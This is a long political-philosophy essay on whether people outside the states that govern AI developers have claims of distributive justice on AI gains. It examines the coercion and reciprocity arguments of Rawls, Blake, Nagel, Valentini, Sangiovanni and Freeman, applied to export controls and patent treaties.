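# Whether people outside the institutions that govern AI developers have a claim of justice on the gains from advanced AI

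## The question and the ideas needed to discuss it

Distributive justice is the part of political philosophy that deals with how income, wealth, opportunities and other benefits should be distributed among people. Until the 1970s, philosophers mostly considered it within a single country. Since then they have also debated whether its principles apply between people in different countries, and advanced AI gives that debate a new case. A few companies in a few countries, here called developers, build the most advanced models. The courts, tax offices and legislatures with power over a developer answer to the people of one state, and everyone who is neither a citizen nor a resident of that state is an outsider. If the gains from advanced AI become very large, do outsiders have a claim of justice on a share of them? Or can they ask only for help when in serious need, and for fair dealing when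 they do business with the developer?

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that the fruits of advanced technology belong to the whole world. They mean that every person, including those who contributed nothing directly to the technology, is owed some material benefit from it, not just an opportunity to benefit. They give five separate arguments, ranging from human rights to the workings of the world economy, because they do not think any one of them is conclusive. Only some of the five are about distributive justice, so a reader could accept the conclusion and still deny that outsiders have a claim of distributive justice.

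Some developers already name humanity as their beneficiary. The *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the company's public purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Adopting such a purpose does not settle what people outside a company may demand of it.

### Four people and four kinds of gain

Suppose a developer in state A makes very large gains from its models, and four people ask for a share:

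- a citizen of A, who has never worked for the developer but lives under the laws that govern it;
- a data worker in B, who labels and corrects training material for the developer under a contract;
- a resident of C, a country that A bars from buying advanced chips;
- a resident of D, who has no dealings with A or with the developer.

We also assume that the developer has kept its contracts and stolen nothing. If it had cheated the data worker of her wages, she would have a complaint in corrective justice, which requires wrongdoers to repair the losses they cause. We could recognize that complaint without a theory of fair shares.

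People in China are in roughly the same position as the resident of C. According to IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a US rule of January 2026 allows chip sales to China only under case-by-case licences, and only for chips that perform no better than Nvidia's H200. The comparison is imperfect because China has its own AI developers and C may have none.

What the four are asking for depends on the kind of gain. Profit and equity go to the company's owners, and at present nearly all of the value is in the equity. The share sale of November 2026 valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, according to The New Indian Express' *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026) gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11%, which comes to an adjusted operating profit of less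 than $2 billion. A scheme that shared out this year's profits would therefore distribute little compared with one that handed out stock, though the stock's value would depend on profits in later years.

Tax revenue goes to whichever states can tax the company, its staff and its shareholders. In the simple case, that is state A, and its legislature decides how to spend the money.

Access to models is a different sort of good, because a developer can sell it or give it away abroad without giving up any ownership. Access already spreads much further than ownership. In September 2025, nearly 80% of consumer use of Claude came from outside the United States, according to the company's own figures, reported in Malay Mail (2025). But people also need an internet connection to use the models, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh point out that about two billion people still have none.

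The gains also include discoveries, such as a proof or the recipe for a drug. One person's use of a discovery leaves no less for anyone else, so discoveries can spread freely if those who hold them allow it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh compare two inventions. The Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons, developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations, while women and children died in births that the forceps might have made safe. Volvo's engineer Nils Bohlin invented the three-point seat belt in 1959, and the company let every other carmaker use the patent without royalties. If a discovery were shared as Volvo shared the seat belt, the resident of D could benefit from it without any government sending her money.

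### Where the gains are now

Computing capacity is the easiest thing to locate. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world total at the end of 2025. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

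Revenue is harder to compare because Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share of certain partner sales. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, puts OpenAI's at $50 billion. By Anthropic's method, OpenAI's figure would be nearer $70 billion, and the two companies' combined revenue would be about $150 billion a year. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what these two do.

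These sums are large for two companies but small for the world as a whole. In August 2026 the whole generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year, which *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts at around a thousandth of the world economy. Divided equally among everyone alive, that revenue would come to roughly $25 each, before deducting costs such as chips. So whether outsiders have a claim is mostly a question about future gains. It still matters, because the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew from $30 billion to $105 billion a year in the first eight months of 2026.

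### Justice and humanitarian duty

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice*, justice concerns what a person is due, so whoever withholds it wrongs her. This distinguishes claims of justice from appeals to kindness: "we demand justice, but we beg for charity or forgiveness". Others may usually enforce a claim of justice, but not always, and in an extreme emergency it may be right to force people to help even where justice does not require it.

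Distributive justice, in the sense that matters for the four people, is also comparative. *Cooperation, Pervasive Impact, and Coercion* (Abizadeh 2007) uses the term this way, for principles concerned with how people fare relative to others as well as in absolute terms. A humanitarian duty is a duty to help people in serious need, and it ends when the need is met. Suppose everyone in D has enough food, a working clinic and a decent school, and the developer's value then triples. A comparative principle might give the resident of D a claim on the increase, but a humanitarian duty would not.

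Gabriel and Kasirzadeh make a similar distinction, calling claims based on human rights "capped" and claims based on fairness uncapped. One person in ten lives on less than $3 a day, so for now both sorts of claim would support many of the same transfers, and the distinction may make little practical difference to someone who cares only about the next ten years. It begins to matter once basic needs are met, or if the gains become far larger than the cost of meeting them.

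Philosophers use the word "justice" differently. Some count a guaranteed minimum for everyone as a requirement of justice in its own right, which doesn't commit them to giving anyone a claim to a share measured against what others have. Those who reject distributive justice across borders often hold that rich countries have strict duties to the very poor, so calling a duty "humanitarian" does not mean it is optional.

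### Site, scope and ground

Disagreements about the site, scope and ground of justice are easily confused. The site is the kind of thing that principles of justice apply to, such as laws, companies or individuals' choices. The scope is the set of people who have claims of justice on one another. The ground is the fact that gives rise to those claims.

For the developer in A, a dispute about site concerns whether principles of justice govern the company's own decisions on prices and pay, or only the tax and property law around it. Whether the resident of D counts at all is a question of scope. The candidate grounds for counting her are that A's laws coerce her, that she takes part in the same economy, or simply that she is a human being. Two people can agree on the site and disagree about the scope. Both might think that justice applies to tax law but not to the company's pricing, while one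 wants A's tax law to serve the poorest people in A and the other wants it to serve the poorest people anywhere.

### Rawls and the basic structure

The modern debate starts from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society under fair conditions, behind a "veil of ignorance" that hid their own place in it from them. He meant these principles to apply to the "basic structure" of society, which is its main political, legal and economic institutions, taken as one system that assigns rights and divides the benefits of cooperation. The basic structure includes the constitution, the law of property, the organisation of the economy and the legal form of the family.

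Rawls had a practical reason for concentrating on institutions. Each subscription sale and employment contract may be fair to both sides, yet over the years many such deals can leave wealth so uneven that later deals are no longer fair, even if nobody cheats. Rawls thought that no rule people could reasonably follow in their daily dealings would prevent this, so he relied on institutions such as taxation to do so.

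His best-known principle, the difference principle, requires economic inequalities to benefit the worst-off as much as possible. High pay for engineers, for example, is just if it makes the economy so much more productive that the poorest end up with more than they would have under any other arrangement. The principle applies to the public rules, and the developer may pay its staff and divide its profits as those rules allow. Applying it mainly involves comparing whole sets of institutions, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on justice does not class it as straightforwardly comparative. But anyone applying it must first work out whose position is the lowest.

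That depends on who is in the comparison. Suppose A can choose between two tax laws for the developer's gains. Under the first, people in the poorest group in A have $30,000 a year each, and those in the poorest group in D have $3,000. Under the second, the figures are $27,000 and $5,000. The difference principle favors the first law if it applies only within A, and the second if it applies to the whole world. If $3,000 is enough to meet serious needs in D, the first law is also compatible with humanitarian duty.

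Rawls applied the principle only within a state, and many readers thought this limit was unjustified. Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge extended his theory to the whole world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013), they argued that international trade and its rules already divide the benefits of cooperation among people everywhere, as a basic structure does. Beitz concluded that the veil of ignorance should hide citizenship too. Pogge called nationality "just one further deep contingency", like race or social class, which people are born into and did not earn.

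Rawls did not accept the extension. The eight principles he listed in *The Law of Peoples* (1999) for relations among organised political societies do not include the difference principle or anything like it. They do include a duty to assist societies too burdened to sustain decent institutions, but that duty ends once those societies can sustain them. After that, on his account, one people may be far richer than another without injustice.

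### The argument in dispute

Readers of *A Theory of Justice* commonly found a short argument behind its restriction to one society. In Abizadeh's reconstruction it runs, in substance:

1. The basic structure is the primary subject of justice.
2. There is no global basic structure.
3. So the scope of justice is not global.

If it works, only one of the four, the citizen of A, has a claim of distributive justice on the gains. Beitz and Pogge criticized the second line of argument. The first is ambiguous because "subject" can mean two things.

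The premise that principles of justice apply to institutions can be a claim about the site of justice, meaning the things its principles regulate, such as tax law and property law. Rawlsians normally intend it this way. On this reading, it does not follow that people outside those institutions have no claim of justice. Safety standards for surgery apply to hospitals, but it would be odd to infer that people who live far from any hospital have no claim to treatment, since they may have a claim to have one built.

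If "subject" means scope, the first line means that only people who already share a basic structure have claims of distributive justice on one another. The conclusion then follows, given the second line. But the first line is then the claim that Beitz's and Pogge's opponents needed to prove, and Abizadeh argues that Rawls's stated reason for it, a practical one about fair background conditions, supports only the reading about site. These objections do not refute *The Law of Peoples*, where Rawls relied on other considerations, including respect for different peoples' choices about saving, education and population.

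Rescuing the argument requires explaining which feature of shared institutions gives people claims on one another's shares. Attempts to do this belong to the first of two families, institution-based views, on which distributive justice arises only among people connected by certain institutions. Defenders of these views disagree about whether the institutions must coerce people, organise their cooperation, or shape their prospects in life. According to the related agency argument, a principle of distributive justice needs an institution with the authority and capacity to carry it out. All of these positions are compatible with claims of justice across borders, and Beitz and Pogge, in the works that began the debate, argued from institutions to a worldwide difference principle. The second family consists of outcome-focused views, defended by Simon Caney and Kok-Chor Tan among others. On these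 views, a distribution can be just or unjust in itself, and institutions are good or bad tools for improving it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh combine the two approaches, allowing that some claims of justice come from shared institutions and others do not. The families differ most clearly over the resident of D. On an outcome-focused view, she has a claim if she is worse off through no fault of her own, whereas on an institution-based view she must first identify an institution that already connects her with A. Since she and A have no dealings, she may have little to cite except the rules of trade and property that both countries live under.

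## State coercion as the reason for sharing

The citizen of A must obey the laws that let the developer's owners keep what it earns. If she refuses to pay her taxes, or copies the developer's software and sells it, A will fine her or send her to prison. The resident of D faces no such threat from A. Several philosophers think this difference settles who has a claim of distributive justice on the gains. They argue that a state that forces people to live by its economic rules must show them that the rules are fair, but doesn't owe this to people it leaves alone.

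### Blake's argument

Michael Blake, in *Distributive Justice, State Coercion, and Autonomy* (2001), accepts that everyone's life matters equally, whatever their citizenship. He does not ask A to care more about its own people. Equal concern, he argues, requires different things of a state depending on what the state does to a person. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Coercion infringes autonomy, meaning a person's control over the course of her own life, because it puts someone else's choice in place of hers.
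2. People cannot be autonomous without a coercive state, since nobody can plan a life without settled and enforceable rules.
3. A state therefore cannot simply stop coercing people, and must justify its coercion to each person it coerces.
4. To justify its rules of property, contract and tax to those who do worst under them, it has to consider how their shares compare with other people's.
5. States do not coerce foreigners in this way.
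6. So a state owes concern for relative shares only to the people who live under its laws.

A state differs from a gunman because people need its enforceable rules. A gunman can put the gun away and leave everyone freer, but if A stopped enforcing its laws, its citizen would have less control over her life, because she could no longer rely on her lease, wages or savings. Blake holds that state coercion must "be either justified or eliminated", and for most of A's law only justification is possible.

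The step from justification to relative shares is harder. Suppose the citizen is a cleaner who earns $30,000 a year, and A lets the developer's shareholders keep nearly all their gains and makes her respect their property. A cannot justify this to her by pointing out that she has enough to eat, because A chose these rules and others might have given her more. Blake thinks A must give her reasons that she could not reasonably reject, and that it can do so only if no other workable scheme would have made people in the worst position better off, a condition close to Rawls's difference principle.

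*Is Coercion a Ground of Distributive Justice?* (Sangiovanni 2016) reports that Blake, in his later book *Justice and Foreign Policy*, holds that every human being, including outsiders, has a claim to the conditions of a minimally autonomous life. On this view, once the resident of D has those conditions, A need not consider how her share compares with a shareholder's.

### Nagel's addition

Thomas Nagel, in *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005), agrees that distributive justice begins with state coercion, but adds that the state must also act in the name of the people it coerces. Such a state presents the law to each citizen as her own and expects her to accept it as well as obey it. Nagel therefore calls citizens "putative joint authors" of the law. They are only putative authors because the state claims to have made the law on a citizen's behalf even if she voted against it or did not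 vote.

On Blake's account, the cleaner's complaint is about what the state does to her. Nagel adds that citizens are joint authors of the law, so each is also responsible for what it does to the others. He objects to arbitrary inequalities among "fellow participants in a collective enterprise of coercively imposed legal and political institutions". If A's company law makes a few thousand shareholders immensely rich and does nothing for the cleaner, her fellow citizens share responsibility for that, and she can ask them why they allow it. The resident of D may be far poorer than the cleaner, but she and the citizens of A are not joint authors of any law, so on Nagel's view A has only humanitarian duties towards her. He also doubts that the rules of international trade involve enough collective action to change this.

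The law can both coerce citizens and make them responsible for what happens to others. A member of a housing cooperative, for example, may have to pay a levy or lose her flat, but she also has a vote on the levy and some responsibility for what it does to her poorer neighbors. *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2018), a set of notes from a course at Pomona College, records a teacher and a student who doubted that citizens could be in both positions. The notes also raise a more serious worry, that if responsibility for the law is what matters, the case for equality seems weaker in a monarchy than in a democracy, because a king's subjects have less to do with the laws.

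### Borders

Abizadeh points out that A coerces outsiders every day. Armed guards keep people from entering without permission, and A may detain or deport those who try. A resident of D is under this threat even if she never plans to travel, much as a citizen of A is under the threat of punishment for crimes she never means to commit. If this is the kind of coercion Blake's argument relies on, the data worker in B, the resident of C and the resident of D all have the claim that he gave only to the citizen.

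Blake anticipates the objection and replies that different kinds of coercion need different kinds of justification, and that keeping someone out of a state is unlike governing her. Abizadeh then asks why only domestic coercion should require concern for relative shares.

The effect of coercion on people's lives does not explain why a state would owe shares only to its citizens, because borders also affect foreigners so much that some sell everything they own and risk drowning to cross them. Another possible explanation is that a state governs its citizens through a legal system and treats foreigners largely by executive decision. Abizadeh is willing to accept that description but thinks it is a terrible excuse, because the state would be justifying its disregard for outsiders' shares by the fact that it coerces them without the protection of law.

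Blake's best answer concerns private law, meaning the rules of property, contract and compensation for injury. These rules set the terms on which people produce and exchange things, so they largely determine who gets what. Abizadeh replies that immigration law does this too. By deciding who may work where, A affects the wages of its own programmers and of programmers in B who would like their jobs.

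Blake can still say that A's private law affects nearly everything its citizen owns, whereas its border closes off one option, however valuable. This seems right, but the difference is one of degree, so it would support a weaker claim for outsiders more readily than no claim.

Abizadeh also argues that Blake's conclusion does not follow from his premises. If the premises are true, state coercion is sufficient for a duty to consider relative shares. But to conclude that A has no such duty to outsiders, Blake must show that coercion is an existence condition, something that must hold before claims of justice arise. People might also have claims on one another's shares because they trade or simply because they are human. Blake could answer that nobody has plausibly explained how anything except coercion creates such claims. That would at least put the burden of proof on his opponents, but his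 argument would then depend on the failure of every rival account rather than on autonomy.

### The tyrant who claims no authority

Nagel has an easier reply about borders. He grants that "immigration policies are simply enforced against the nationals of other states", but holds that A does not owe them the kind of justification it owes its citizens, because it does not make its border laws in their name or ask them to accept those laws. Valentini, in *Coercion and (Global) Justice* (2011), answers that a highwayman does not claim to rob travelers in their own name either, yet he still has to justify pointing a gun at them.

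Nagel's condition would also let a government escape the demands of justice by dropping any pretence of acting for its own subjects. A dictator who ruled openly by terror would not owe his subjects the fair shares he would owe them if he claimed to rule on their behalf. A. J. Julius raised this objection in the article *Nagel's Atlas* (2006). Harry (2005), in a blog post of the same name, admired how Julius started from Nagel's own assumptions and still concluded that the boundaries of justice are global. Abizadeh makes the same objection and adds that the closer a tyranny comes to outright slavery, the less Nagel could criticize it as unjust.

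Nagel anticipated part of this objection and tried to show that colonial rule meets his condition, because colonial governments expected their subjects to uphold the law and claimed to serve their interests. A published defense of Nagel extends this answer to Julius's cases. According to this defense, real states, and the imaginary ones that matter to the argument, claim that people have a duty to obey even when they rule by fear, so their subjects can demand justice on Nagel's own terms. Immigration control differs, the defense holds, because the state does not ask the people it turns away to accept its treatment of them.

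This deals with most actual tyrannies, since a regime that issues laws and holds trials is plainly claiming obedience, but not with all possible ones. As Abizadeh notes, if acting in someone's name is a separate condition from coercing her, there must be some conceivable case of coercion without it, and on Nagel's view the victim in that case has no claim to a fair share. Nagel's defenders could accept this and reply, with some justification, that the wrong of slavery lies in the enslavement itself, not in the distribution of income. But on Nagel's view, slaves would acquire a claim to fair shares if the state began to call them citizens and changed nothing else, and it is hard to see why the change of title should matter so much.

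### A state without police

If fair shares do not depend on a state's claim to authority, perhaps they don't depend on its use of force either. Sangiovanni argues that they don't, using an imagined case. A terrorist attack disables the police, the army and anyone who might replace them, leaving a previously just state unable to enforce its laws for several years. Crime rises somewhat, but most people keep obeying the law, partly out of solidarity, and they know that others will too. The legislature still meets, and the state still collects taxes and provides its usual services. Then a group of rich citizens announces that they no longer have to pay the high taxes that keep shares equal, because nobody is coercing anyone.

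Most readers will think the rich citizens are wrong. If they are, coercion is not necessary for claims to a fair share. Blake replies that such a society is unlikely to exist. Sangiovanni thinks this is beside the point, since the example is meant to remove coercion and keep everything else the same. Blake also suggests that a subtler threat remains, because the community could deprive lawbreakers of legal protection. Sangiovanni then changes the example so that people who stop paying face no consequences and keep all their rights, and everyone knows this. The change does not seem to strengthen the rich citizens' case.

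A defender of Blake might say that neighbors' disapproval of people who stop paying these taxes is still a form of coercion. But ordinary disapproval of cheating doesn't seem to violate anyone's autonomy. Disapproval of people who stop paying would violate their autonomy only if they had no duty to pay, and whether they have that duty is the question at issue.

Sangiovanni's other objection is that the interests of people who are not coerced can justify coercion. Suppose someone threatens to break your arm unless you hand over your car, because he needs it to save ten people from drowning. If the threat is justifiable, it is because of the interests of the ten people, whom nobody has coerced. The same reasoning could apply to A's taxes. When A taxes the developer's shareholders, it coerces them and owes them a reason. That reason could be the needs of the cleaner in A, but nothing about coercion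 prevents it from being the needs of the resident of D. So A's duty to justify itself to the people it coerces does not imply that only their shares count.

This seems the most damaging objection to Blake because, even if coercion needs a special justification, it undermines his claim that the justification must include fair shares for those coerced. Sangiovanni, who himself bases equality on reciprocity among people who sustain a state, concludes that coercion does not help explain what anyone owes.

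*A Brief for Pluralism* defends a smaller role for coercion, based on a right to freedom. Coercive rule is legitimate only if the people under it can consent, object or resist in some meaningful way, which requires being able to reason and make plans. For that they need enough food and water, and usually shelter, schooling and health care. If they cannot get these things otherwise, whoever rules them by force must provide them. On this argument, coercion creates a duty to the people subjected to it, though Sangiovanni had denied that it could. The duty does not extend to equality. Once the cleaner can feed herself, get medical care and take part in politics, the argument gives her no claim on the shareholders' further gains.

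### Coercion by systems of rules

Blake and Nagel picture a state that gives orders and threatens those who disobey. Valentini thinks this picture is too narrow for anyone who cares about freedom. A thief who secretly empties someone's bank account makes no threat, yet leaves her less able to live as she chooses. Valentini therefore defines interactional coercion more broadly. One agent coerces another if it foreseeably and avoidably places non-trivial constraints on the other's freedom, compared with the freedom the other would have had without the intervention. By this definition, a company head who dismisses half the staff coerces them. He may have good reasons, such as saving the company from bankruptcy, but he owes them an explanation.

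Valentini also defines systemic coercion, in which the constraints come from a system of rules. Her definition covers a society where no law discriminates between racial groups but widespread prejudice keeps members of one group out of good schools and jobs. No single agent is responsible, but the people who sustain the practice coerce the excluded group in her sense, and a state may be needed to remedy this. She accuses Blake and Nagel of a "fetishism of state coercion" because they treat the state as the source of a problem it often exists to solve. For her, a state is an instrumental condition of justice, a means of meeting claims that already exist, and not an existence condition.

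International rules and policies can then count as coercion too. American and European farm subsidies lower the prices that farmers in poor countries can get, leaving some of them destitute, even though the subsidies involve no threats against anyone abroad. When countries compete for investment by cutting taxes on capital, they make it harder for one another to pay for schools and pensions. Valentini thinks such practices need to be justified to the people they constrain.

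The argument from coercion depends on the comparison used to decide whether someone has become less free. Blake compares a person's position with the one she morally ought to be in, so a country coerces a poorer one in trade talks only if its terms would leave the poorer country with less than it has a right to. Sangiovanni shows that, on this view, a perfectly just state would not be coercing a murderer by imprisoning him, or a taxpayer by taxing her, since neither ends up worse off than they ought to be. The demand for equality would then apply to every state except the most just ones. Valentini avoids this problem by comparing people's freedom only with what it would be without the intervention or under a different system of rules.

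Valentini's comparison makes almost any system coercive, because almost any system leaves someone less free than some alternative would. She accepts that even a democracy coerces the person who would otherwise be its dictator. For her this means only that the system needs a justification, which in the dictator's case is easy to give. But if nearly all rules coerce somebody, finding coercion across borders settles very little about what justice requires. Valentini also accepts that problems of justice between countries may call for fairer bargaining or new bodies to coordinate taxes, and need not call for the principles that apply within a state.

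### Export controls

A coercion-based view should favor the claim of the resident of C, because A has deliberately kept something from her country. American chip controls show how far such a policy can reach. Chinese developers had been renting computing power from data centers in other countries, which let them use Nvidia chips without importing them. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026), a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access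 entirely.

Whom the rule coerces depends on the definition of coercion. If coercion means a command backed by a threat, the United States coerces the firms that need the licenses. It doesn't coerce an engineer at Moonshot, who receives no orders but finds that nobody will rent her the chips. By Valentini's definition it coerces the engineer too, because it knowingly removes an option she would otherwise have had, and a delay of months is serious for a developer. The claim of coercion is weaker for someone in China who only wants to use a good model and can find another one. Under Blake's comparison with what people ought to have, the answer depends on whether the engineer had a right to rent the chips, which is much of what the two sides disagree about.

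If Nvidia had decided on its own never to sell to C, people there would be just as short of chips, but this would not count as coercion under Valentini's comparison, because Nvidia would have done nothing to them. A resident of C may therefore have a complaint against A's government without having one against any of A's companies.

A chip control resembles domestic law in that it is a standing legal rule about who may trade with whom, and it affects what people abroad can produce. A cannot excuse it as an executive act outside the law. But it covers one kind of good, and it does not decide who owns land in C, what taxes people pay there or which contracts its courts enforce. The most interesting case for Nagel would be a foreign data center that had to follow the American rule in its own country. The United States would be requiring its operators to obey a law, which goes beyond keeping people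 out with a border fence. But it would not be making the rule in their name, and it requires nothing of the engineer, so Nagel would probably recognize no claim to a comparative share in either case.

Even if A coerces the resident of C and owes her a justification, it may not owe her a share. Blake's principle allows a state either to justify its coercion or to end it. A could not end its property law without making its citizens' lives unmanageable, but it could end a chip control quickly. If the control exists only to keep A's companies ahead, the obvious remedy is to repeal it. If it keeps chips out of weapons that threaten a neighboring country, the neighbors' safety may be enough to justify it, just as saving the ten drowning people justified taking the car.

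A might still owe something to blameless people in C whom the control harms. Someone who breaks into a stranger's cabin to survive a storm does nothing wrong, but should pay for the broken door. The payment depends on the damage, not on how rich the person later becomes. Similarly, A's debt to the resident of C would depend on how much the control harmed her, not on the developer's profits. *A Brief for Pluralism* offers her little more, since its duty to secure basic capacities falls on those who rule people by force, and A does not rule C by refusing to sell it chips.

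China's draft export controls of October 2026 would constrain people differently. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes a list of 23 AI technologies, including ones that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use them through websites, apps and programming interfaces. It also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

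Under such rules, a hospital in another country could send questions to a restricted Chinese model but might be unable to run a copy on its own machines. How much freedom the hospital loses depends on what freedom means, which Valentini leaves open. The loss may be small if freedom means having options, because the hospital can still use the model. It is greater if freedom means not being at someone else's mercy, because the company or the Chinese government could cut off the service. In either case, a reliable supply or a copy of the model would address the hospital's complaint, but a share of the company's profits would not.

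### Intellectual property treaties

Outsiders have a better case against treaties on patents and copyright, because these treaties shape property law, which Blake's argument relies on most. The TRIPS agreement requires members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) to offer patents lasting at least twenty years and to protect computer programs by copyright, though the poorest members have extra time to comply. Suppose the developer uses its models to find a drug and patents it in D. If a chemist in D makes the drug without a license, D's courts will stop her. The developer's profit in D depends on that threat of enforcement, although the threat comes from D and not from A.

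Blake and Nagel could say that D is coercing the chemist under its own law and in her name, so D, rather than A, must justify the patent to her. A would be responsible only if it had forced D to adopt the law, and D joined the WTO by choice. In Valentini's 2009 draft of *Coercion and (Global) Justice*, critics of the trade system reply that poor countries cannot realistically stay out of it. Its defenders answer that if membership is so valuable, the system must be helping the poor. They compare the system to a passer-by who offers to save a drowning child, not to someone who pushed the child in.

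This answer depends on how D would fare if it alone stayed outside the WTO while nearly everyone else traded under WTO rules. In the published version, Valentini rejects that comparison and instead considers how people would fare if the rules were different, or if no single set of rules dominated trade and countries still traded with one another. At least some people would be freer in such a world, so the existing rules coerce them and need a justification.

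Patents show why this matters to the resident of D. Under a treaty that let poor countries copy medicines after five years, she might be able to afford the drug much sooner. The usual justification for making her wait is that without patents nobody would pay to discover drugs, so she would have no drug at all. That is a good reason if it is true, but it justifies only as much protection as inventors need. If AI made it much cheaper to discover and test drugs, the same reason would support shorter patents or lower prices in D.

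A claim to justification is much closer to a claim to a share for patents than for chips. A patent exists to give one party the gains from a discovery for a number of years, so nobody can justify it to the resident of D without discussing how those gains should be divided. If Blake's standard applied, the treaty would have to leave the poorest people in all member countries at least as well off as any workable alternative would. Valentini's argument supports a weaker demand, that the rules be compatible with everyone's freedom. This might mean cheaper licenses for poor countries without any general sharing of profits.

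If D belongs to the treaty, the resident of D could make this claim even though she has never dealt with A, but only about gains that depend on the treaty. Many of the developer's gains may depend more on secrecy. If it keeps its best models on its own servers, it can exclude people in D without asking any court there to threaten anyone, much as the Chamberlens stopped other midwives from using forceps by keeping them secret.

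## Cooperation, reciprocity and contribution to AI

A developer that keeps its models secret may not need a court in D to protect its profits, but it cannot build the models alone. It relies on people who obey the law, teach its engineers, mine the metals in its chips and write the text its models learn from. Some philosophers think that such joint effort, rather than the threat of force, gives people claims on one another's shares. Samuel Freeman and Andrea Sangiovanni use this idea to argue that such claims hold largely within a single state. But much of the work behind AI happens outside A, so the idea may support more claims from people in other states than they want to allow.

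### Freeman on political cooperation

Freeman, in *The Social and Institutional Bases of Distributive Justice*, starts from the laws of property, contract, sale and inheritance that make an economy possible, and from the legislature and courts that a society needs to write, interpret and change them. Anthropic's equity depends on such laws because a share is a set of legal rights, such as the right to sell it or to receive any dividends. Without company law, there would still be engineers and computers but no shares for investors to buy.

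Freeman takes distributive justice to be the problem of designing these rules fairly. People gain claims by following the rules and doing their part in economic production, and these claims cover opportunities and positions of responsibility as well as income. On this view, the cleaner in A has a claim to a fair share, but the resident of D has none because she neither works in A's economy nor helps to maintain its institutions.

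Freeman rejects coercion as the basis of these claims because that basis makes a fair share look like compensation for lost freedom. He also separates distributive justice from redress for poverty, disability or bad luck. Even if nobody were poor and everyone with a disability had the help they needed, people would still have to decide who should own companies and what engineers should earn. Freeman thinks many arguments for global distributive justice go wrong by starting from desperate poverty. Poverty in D may call for a remedy, perhaps a worldwide one, but in his view it doesn't entitle anyone there to a share of A's output.

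Trade is still open to criticism. Freeman thinks that international institutions should meet standards of economic justice, a wider category that includes distributive justice, but that none of them yet performs the kind of function that calls for distributive principles. In a 2006 passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he describes the many statutes and court rulings behind a modern economy and concludes: "Nothing comparable to the basic structure of society exists on the global level."

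### Sangiovanni on reciprocity

Freeman focuses mainly on who makes the economic rules, while Sangiovanni's 2007 theory focuses more on who keeps them working. Heaney (2016) explains the theory in detail in *Revising Sangiovanni's reciprocity-based internationalism*. According to the theory, people need certain collective goods, such as physical safety, secure property and functioning markets, to form and carry out a plan of life. They supply these goods together by obeying the law, paying taxes and keeping to common rules, and Sangiovanni holds that those who do so owe one another a fair return.

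An engineer at the developer might earn $1 million a year. Her skills bring in that much only because millions of other people, including the cleaner, respect contracts, pay for courts and leave her property alone. The engineer's success therefore depends partly on the cleaner, and Sangiovanni concludes that the institutions they both sustain should aim at equality between them.

He thinks this holds even in a "nightwatchman state", which provides only police, courts and an army. Its richest residents can't settle their debt just by paying for the police, since they could not have acquired or kept their wealth without everyone else's compliance. The exact size of a contribution doesn't matter either, so someone who does slightly more than her neighbor to keep the system going does not gain a larger claim.

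Sangiovanni finds much less of this joint provision between countries, because international bodies have narrow powers and rely on states to keep order and run legal systems. He therefore holds that citizens of one state owe one another equality, members of a body like the European Union owe one another something less, and people who have no relations at all have no duties of reciprocity to one another.

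The step from a fair return to equality needs more support. Suppose ten neighbors maintain a private road, and one of them uses it to build a haulage business that makes her rich. The others could ask her to pay more towards the upkeep, but hardly to split her profits equally with them. Sangiovanni could reply that a legal system, unlike a road, also determines which profits are hers. That seems a good reply, but it moves him closer to Freeman, because the claim to equality would then come mostly from the rules' power to define ownership and less from anyone's effort in maintaining them.

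### Three ways in which justice may need institutions

Freeman and Sangiovanni argue that claims to equality do not hold between A and D because the institutions that join A's citizens do not join A and D. Abizadeh replies that institutions might be an existence condition of justice (needed for its demands to arise), an instrumental condition (needed to bring it about), or a constitutive condition (part of what it consists in).

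A fair trial has conditions of all three kinds. A charge is an existence condition, because a person nobody has accused has no claim to a trial. An impartial judge is a constitutive condition, because a trial without one is not fair. A courtroom is an instrumental condition. If the town has no courtroom, the accused still has a claim to a fair trial, and the town ought to find or build a room.

Rawls focused on the basic structure for a practical reason: it keeps the background to people's deals fair. Abizadeh argues that, on this reasoning, the basic structure is like the courtroom. Where people have no dealings with one another, the cooperation theory has nothing to regulate. Where they deal with one another under unjust institutions, justice requires them to reform those institutions, and where they have no common institutions, it requires them to build some if they can. So the lack of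 a common tax authority between A and D may be a reason to create one.

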